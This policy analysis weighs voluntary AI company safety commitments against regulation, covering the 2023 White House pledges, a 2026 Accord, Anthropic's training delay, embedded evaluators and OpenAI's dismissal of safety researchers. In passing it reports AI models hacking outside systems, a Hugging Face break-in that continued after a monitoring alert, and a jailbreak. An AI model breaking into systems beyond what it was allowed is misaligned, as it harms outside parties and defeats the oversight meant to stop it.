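Companies' own decisions sometimes protect the public sooner than a law could, but companies' record is too uneven for their decisions to replace regulation. Sixteen companies made safety promises to the White House in 2023 and 2024, and researchers later found public evidence for only about half of what the companies had promised. Six companies signed the White House Accord in September 2026, and nobody can directly enforce it. Anthropic has since delayed training its next model, although no law required it to. OpenAI has let outside evaluators in, but it dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that outsiders can't resolve.

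### The case for self-regulation

The companies that build frontier models know the most about them, because their staff watch a model's abilities develop during training and can read the logs of everything it does. Anthropic recognized what Mythos could do and restricted it through Project Glasswing almost two months before Executive Order 14409 gave the government a process for such models.

Companies can also act quickly. Anthropic built a filter against the June jailbreak in less than three weeks, while New York took nine months to settle the final text of a law its legislature had already passed. Voluntary measures also let companies try different methods and aim for more than minimizing their legal risk, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). A company that follows a detailed statute may do only what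 the statute lists, even if its staff know of a newer danger.

Even without a safety law, a careless company can lose customers and be sued by victims. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made the commercial argument for safety at the White House in September, saying that "safety is how trust is earned," according to Basu.

Regulation also carries the risk of bad law. Kristian Stout, quoted in the International Center for Law & Economics' *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), welcomed the June order because it kept testing voluntary. But he warned that a review built on classified benchmarks could "grow teeth later" and become a bottleneck that only the richest companies could get through. He cited the 1990s, when the government restricted exports of encryption and proposed the Clipper Chip, which would have let officials decrypt phone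 calls. Ten days after Stout's warning, the Commerce Department forced two models offline over a jailbreak that was probably minor. This is good evidence that officials can misjudge a release too, although they were using a law Congress had written for other purposes.

Stout also argued that models gradually get better at finding flaws, so a single release may add too little risk to justify a federal review. That may be true of finding flaws, but Mythos was a sudden leap in exploiting them.

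### The case against

Competition makes caution expensive. Suppose two companies could each spend two more months on safeguards before releasing a model. A company that waits alone loses $3 billion in sales to the other, but if both wait, each loses only $500 million. The safeguards would prevent $2 billion in expected damage per model, of which the company would bear $600 million through lawsuits and lost customers. Neither company will wait alone, because it would give up $3 billion to save $600 million. Each would gain from a rule that required both to wait. If each company's share of the damage were only $400 million, both would oppose even that rule, although the public would still be much better off with it.

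The companies could try to agree on a delay themselves, but competitors who jointly hold back products risk breaking antitrust law. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. Sharing test methods is probably much safer legally than agreeing on release dates, but only an agreement on release dates would solve the problem in the example.

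Self-regulation also leaves safety decisions to people who gain from a release. OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The news does not seem to have deterred investors. On the day it came out, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Basu. Investors might have paid even more without the break-ins, but reputation looks like a weak restraint on a company growing this fast.

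Promises do not bind companies that refuse to make them, and the public has no vote on how other companies keep theirs. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that it was crucial for the leading labs' intentions to match the public interest. Voters cannot replace a company's directors if its intentions do not match that interest.

Even the argument that developers know their models best has limits. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, says that the federal government has capabilities "no private company can replicate", including classified intelligence and secure computing. The NSA knows much more than a developer does about who would want to use a model in an attack. The blueprint also says that choices about frontier AI should go through democratic processes.

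### What companies promised in 2023

Seven companies made commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They made eight promises:

- test models internally and externally, including for hacking ability;
- share information about risks with governments and other companies;
- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
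- help people identify AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on models' abilities and limits;
- research the risks to society;
- use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

The companies said they would keep these promises until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Trump's revocation of Biden's AI order in January 2025 did not cancel the promises.

Wang and colleagues divided the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats. They searched each company's public documents up to December 31, 2024, and gave a point only when they found enough evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

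The average score was 53 percent. No company satisfied every indicator.

| Company | Indicators satisfied | Signed the 2026 Accord? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes |
| Google | 77% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | No |
| Amazon | 67% | No |
| Meta | 67% | Yes |
| Nvidia | 50% | Yes |
| Apple | 13% | No |
| xAI | Made no commitments in 2023 | Yes |

The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, and averaged 74 percent, compared with 41 percent for the other ten. This is some evidence that such groups help, but companies that already cared about safety were more likely to join.

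Companies scored worst on preventing theft and hacking. They averaged 17 percent on protecting model weights, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, which can't be right, since only five companies scored above zero and none scored above 66.7 percent.) Only Anthropic described a program against insider threats. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through their testing agreements with what is now CAISI.

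These figures measure what companies published, so a company that guarded its model weights well but said nothing about it would score zero on that item. But the scoring was also generous in places, since companies that made no audio or image models got full marks for labeling AI-generated content, and companies did not lose points for contradictory behavior. The study cannot show how much the promises changed companies' behavior, because some companies may have done the same things anyway.

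For an earlier review, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues, she found progress on testing and marking AI-generated content, but less progress on sharing information and public reporting. The two reviews mostly agree. Companies did more of what was useful for their products and less of what would have let outsiders check them.

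Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this. Nobody was responsible for monitoring them, and the wording was often too vague to show when a company had done enough. They recommend that commitments be precise, target the right kind of company, and come with evidence that the public can verify.

### How companies changed their own rules

A company's own safety framework is more specific than a pledge to the White House. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their own thresholds. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But companies can still rewrite their frameworks, and several have done so.

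OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, says the company may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The company promises to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. OpenAI is being honest here about how competition works, but the clause also lets the least careful developer affect everyone's standards. Google DeepMind, by contrast, expanded its framework in September 2025 by adding harmful manipulation to the risks it covers.

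Anthropic made the most significant change. In 2023 it promised not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safety measures, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, as Time reported in *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026). Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if it paused alone while less careful developers continued. It promised instead to publish regular reports on risk, and said it would consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

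Companies need to be able to revise their safety frameworks, because tests go out of date within months and a fixed framework would soon require the wrong precautions. But a company tends to reconsider a rule when the rule is about to constrain it. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats that its security standard had to cover, shortly before it released the first model to which it applied that standard. The change may have been reasonable, but the company was deciding for itself whether it had to meet its own requirement. Companies' commitments would be more reliable if changes needed a regulator's approval or took effect only after a waiting period.

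### The White House Accord

*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) describes Semafor and Politico reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wrote the first draft of the Accord. The idea came from a conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg circulated the text before the White House lunch on September 29, and Huang helped gather support. Johnson had been saying that companies could police themselves, and he could now cite the Accord.

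Trump signed it with Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Huang and Zuckerberg. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so later White House statements name SpaceX instead. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed. More than 30 people sat around the table, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

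The text has fewer than 400 words. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
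3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that several of the practices were already in place at the six companies. OpenAI, for example, had internal controls and a monitoring tool before the Hugging Face break-in, but staff let the test continue after the tool raised an alert. The board committee might be the most useful safeguard, because it could bring such warnings to people who do not work on the product. Musk said the executives had in effect agreed to "grading each other's homework".

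The Accord is better than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because it applies to companies that train and deploy frontier models and so does not set the same terms for very different businesses. But it does not define adequate controls or require anyone to publish an audit, the two main problems Wang and colleagues identified a year earlier.

#### What "morally binding" means in law

The phrase has no legal effect. A contract normally needs each side to give something in exchange, and the government promised the companies nothing. The president's signature did not turn the text into an order or give any agency new powers. The French lawyer Eric Barbry asked AFP, "Who will punish companies if they fail to comply?" But he added that companies cannot simply ignore such codes, particularly when demands for regulation are growing.

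A company could still face legal consequences for breaking its promises. Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just "Voluntary"* argued that the Federal Trade Commission could enforce the 2023 pledges, though the law firm conceded that words like "prioritizing" gave companies leeway. The commission would have to show that a broken promise was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that mattered to them. It usually can't fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order, and violating that order leads to fines.

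The commission has recently focused on other issues. In July 2026 it proposed a policy statement on AI companies that distort their systems' answers for undisclosed purposes, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). The firm says the commission is keeping its authority over deceptive claims while limiting enforcement that might slow innovation. The commission could bring a case about a missing safety audit under that authority, but such a case does not look like a priority.

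Two other laws could give the Accord some legal force. If a company copies its Accord promises into the framework it publishes under SB 53, California can seek penalties when the company breaks them. Under securities law, a company that sells shares to the public, as Anthropic plans to do, can be liable if it misleads investors about its safety controls.

#### The deadlines

The September text had no dates. On December 3, the companies met with the administration's Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, and agreed on five dates, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

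| Deadline | What each company agreed to do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a release |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, when the audit must end, and who sees the results |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How long the timeline may be |
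| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | How strict the standards must be |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | What follows if it does not meet |

The dates make the Accord easier to check and perhaps to enforce. It is hard to prove that a company's controls are not "robust", but anyone can ask on January 1 whether it has hired an auditor. The last promise is weaker because the companies will only "aim to" have the committee meet, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

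Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they must have minimum standards for the auditors to check. An auditor could use that month to prepare, or it could help write the standards and then have to judge its own work. Deutscher mentions an outside auditing framework that the start-up AIUC released in 2025 with advice from AI companies and their corporate customers, but the Accord does not require anyone to use it.

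Vice President JD Vance presented the Accord as an example of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Eight days before the signing, more than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, asked for mandatory tests and outside reviews of the leading models, according to AFP. The United States, Britain, France, China and Russia did not join them.

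### Companies that slowed down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. He said no incident had led to the decision. Anthropic has also stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

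This is the best evidence for self-regulation in 2026, because Anthropic accepted a commercial cost that no official had demanded. The 14-day wait concerns a company's internal use of its own models, which the federal testing program hardly covers.

Anthropic's training delay probably has little effect on the industry as a whole. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, and its competitors have not agreed to wait. The delay could still be worthwhile if it makes Anthropic's next model safer, which is a better test of its value than how much it slows the industry.

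Waiting was also easier for Anthropic than it would be for most companies. Its Fable 5.2 led one independent ranking of models in November, so Anthropic risked losing its lead rather than falling further behind. A company in third place would face much stronger pressure to continue. Anthropic alone will decide when its filters are good enough to resume public releases, as it did in June.

OpenAI has held back too. It halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, the day before the Accord, according to Rugaber and colleagues. "We are pacing our progress, which includes sometimes not training a model," its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on CNBC. He also said OpenAI would postpone selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. OpenAI took these steps after months of incidents, which suggests that embarrassment and the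 threat of regulation influence companies. But the restraint came after outsiders had already been harmed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, now had access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In mid-November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask the group to delay publication.

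This is a clear improvement on the narrow review that OpenAI allowed after the Hugging Face break-in. People who work inside a company can notice problems that nobody thought to put in a report. The right to publish also matters, because management can easily ignore an evaluator who may only advise it.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the government examiners who work inside large banks, but bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks. They can demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices. METR can tell the public what it finds, whereas bank examiners normally keep their findings confidential, but it can work inside Anthropic only with the company's permission. A company can withdraw such permission, as Anthropic reportedly did in September when it left Britain's AI Security Institute out of testing before the release of Mythos 5.1.

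The limits on publication are harder for outsiders to judge. A company has good reasons to remove customer data or details of an unpatched flaw. But readers of a redacted report can't tell whether the missing passage was dangerous to publish or only embarrassing to the company. An independent referee for disputed redactions would help, as would a short limit on how long publication can be delayed.

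### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On October 9, between the signing of the Accord and its agreements with evaluators, OpenAI announced that it had fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

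The researchers reject that account and say that OpenAI put its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have shared something that company policy did not allow, and OpenAI may have enforced the policy more strictly because the information was unwelcome. Outsiders can't judge this without seeing the messages and the policy and knowing how OpenAI treated similar breaches in other departments. OpenAI's agreement with METR a month later suggests that it did not object to METR itself, but it may have wanted to control what METR learned.

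The law might not have protected the researchers even if their account is right. SB 53's whistleblower rules may well cover all three, but the rules do not protect reports to an outside evaluator such as METR. A company can invite outside evaluators and still punish an employee for telling them too much. Lawmakers who want to rely on such evaluators could close this gap by extending the protection to reports made to them.

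The case is also relevant to the companies' 2023 promises, which included "empowering trust and safety teams". OpenAI was the highest scorer, but this was one of the five indicators on which it did not get a point.

### Nuclear power and chemicals

After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why it worked. Another serious accident at any plant could have ended nuclear power across the country, so each company needed the others to be careful. The institute graded the plants, and chief executives learned the results in front of their peers.

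Peer pressure was not always enough. The institute criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had slept on duty. The institute's criticism helped force out the utility's leaders only after the shutdown. Rees concludes that self-regulation depended on a government regulator that could act when self-regulation failed.

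The chemical industry started its Responsible Care program in the United States in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow a code of safety and environmental practices, but at first the program had no outside inspections and no real penalties. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. Members were not improving any faster, and the results suggested that they were improving more slowly. Companies could apparently join to improve their reputation while leaving the work to other members.

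As with nuclear utilities in the 1980s, a disaster at one AI company could bring strict rules for all of them. But most of those utilities had local monopolies and could share safety lessons without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers every few months, and no regulator has clear authority to shut down a dangerous model. For now, the Accord is more like early Responsible Care than the nuclear institute. That could change if companies face consequences for bad audit results.

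### Voluntary standards with law behind them

Most serious proposals let companies or private experts work out the details of safety rules and then give the result some legal force. Few people in the debate want officials to write every rule or want to leave everything to companies.

The simplest approach is to require a company to follow its own rules, as SB 53 does. The rules still draw on the company's technical knowledge, but the company can protect itself by promising little. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a minimum that every company's rules must meet.

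Congress could also turn existing promises into law. The Accord allows for this "over time". OpenAI's June proposal would build a federal law from the state laws, an approach OpenAI calls "reverse federalism", as Khan explains. Another model is the securities industry, where a private body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the rules and can overturn the body's penalties. A similar arrangement would let AI companies update technical standards quickly without giving them the final word. It would also cover competitors that prefer to stay out, because membership is generally mandatory for stockbrokers.

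Mandatory audits would let the public learn whether companies keep their promises. Barbry objects that an audit will not stop an incident. That is true of an audit by itself, but a law could also require companies to publish the main findings and fix serious problems before the next release. Illinois will require companies to publish the main findings from 2028, but it will not require the fixes.

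Liability would let companies choose their own safety methods but make them pay when those methods fail. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing AI's harms takes "robust legal liability" as well as regulation and a change in the race between developers. He said the American people now bear the costs of the companies' unsafe decisions. In the earlier example with two companies, full liability would raise each company's share of the expected damage from $600 million to $2 billion. That is still less than the $3 billion it would lose by waiting alone, so liability would weaken the incentive to go ahead but not remove it.

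Courts could use voluntary standards to decide whether a company had been careful enough. A developer that ignored the Accord's controls would then find it harder to defend itself, even if it had never signed. But victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used, and a small developer could go bankrupt long before it had paid for the damage from a disaster. Congress could require developers of the most dangerous models to carry insurance, which would give insurers a reason to inspect them. Insurance would be hard to price, though, because nobody has yet had to pay for a catastrophe caused by AI.
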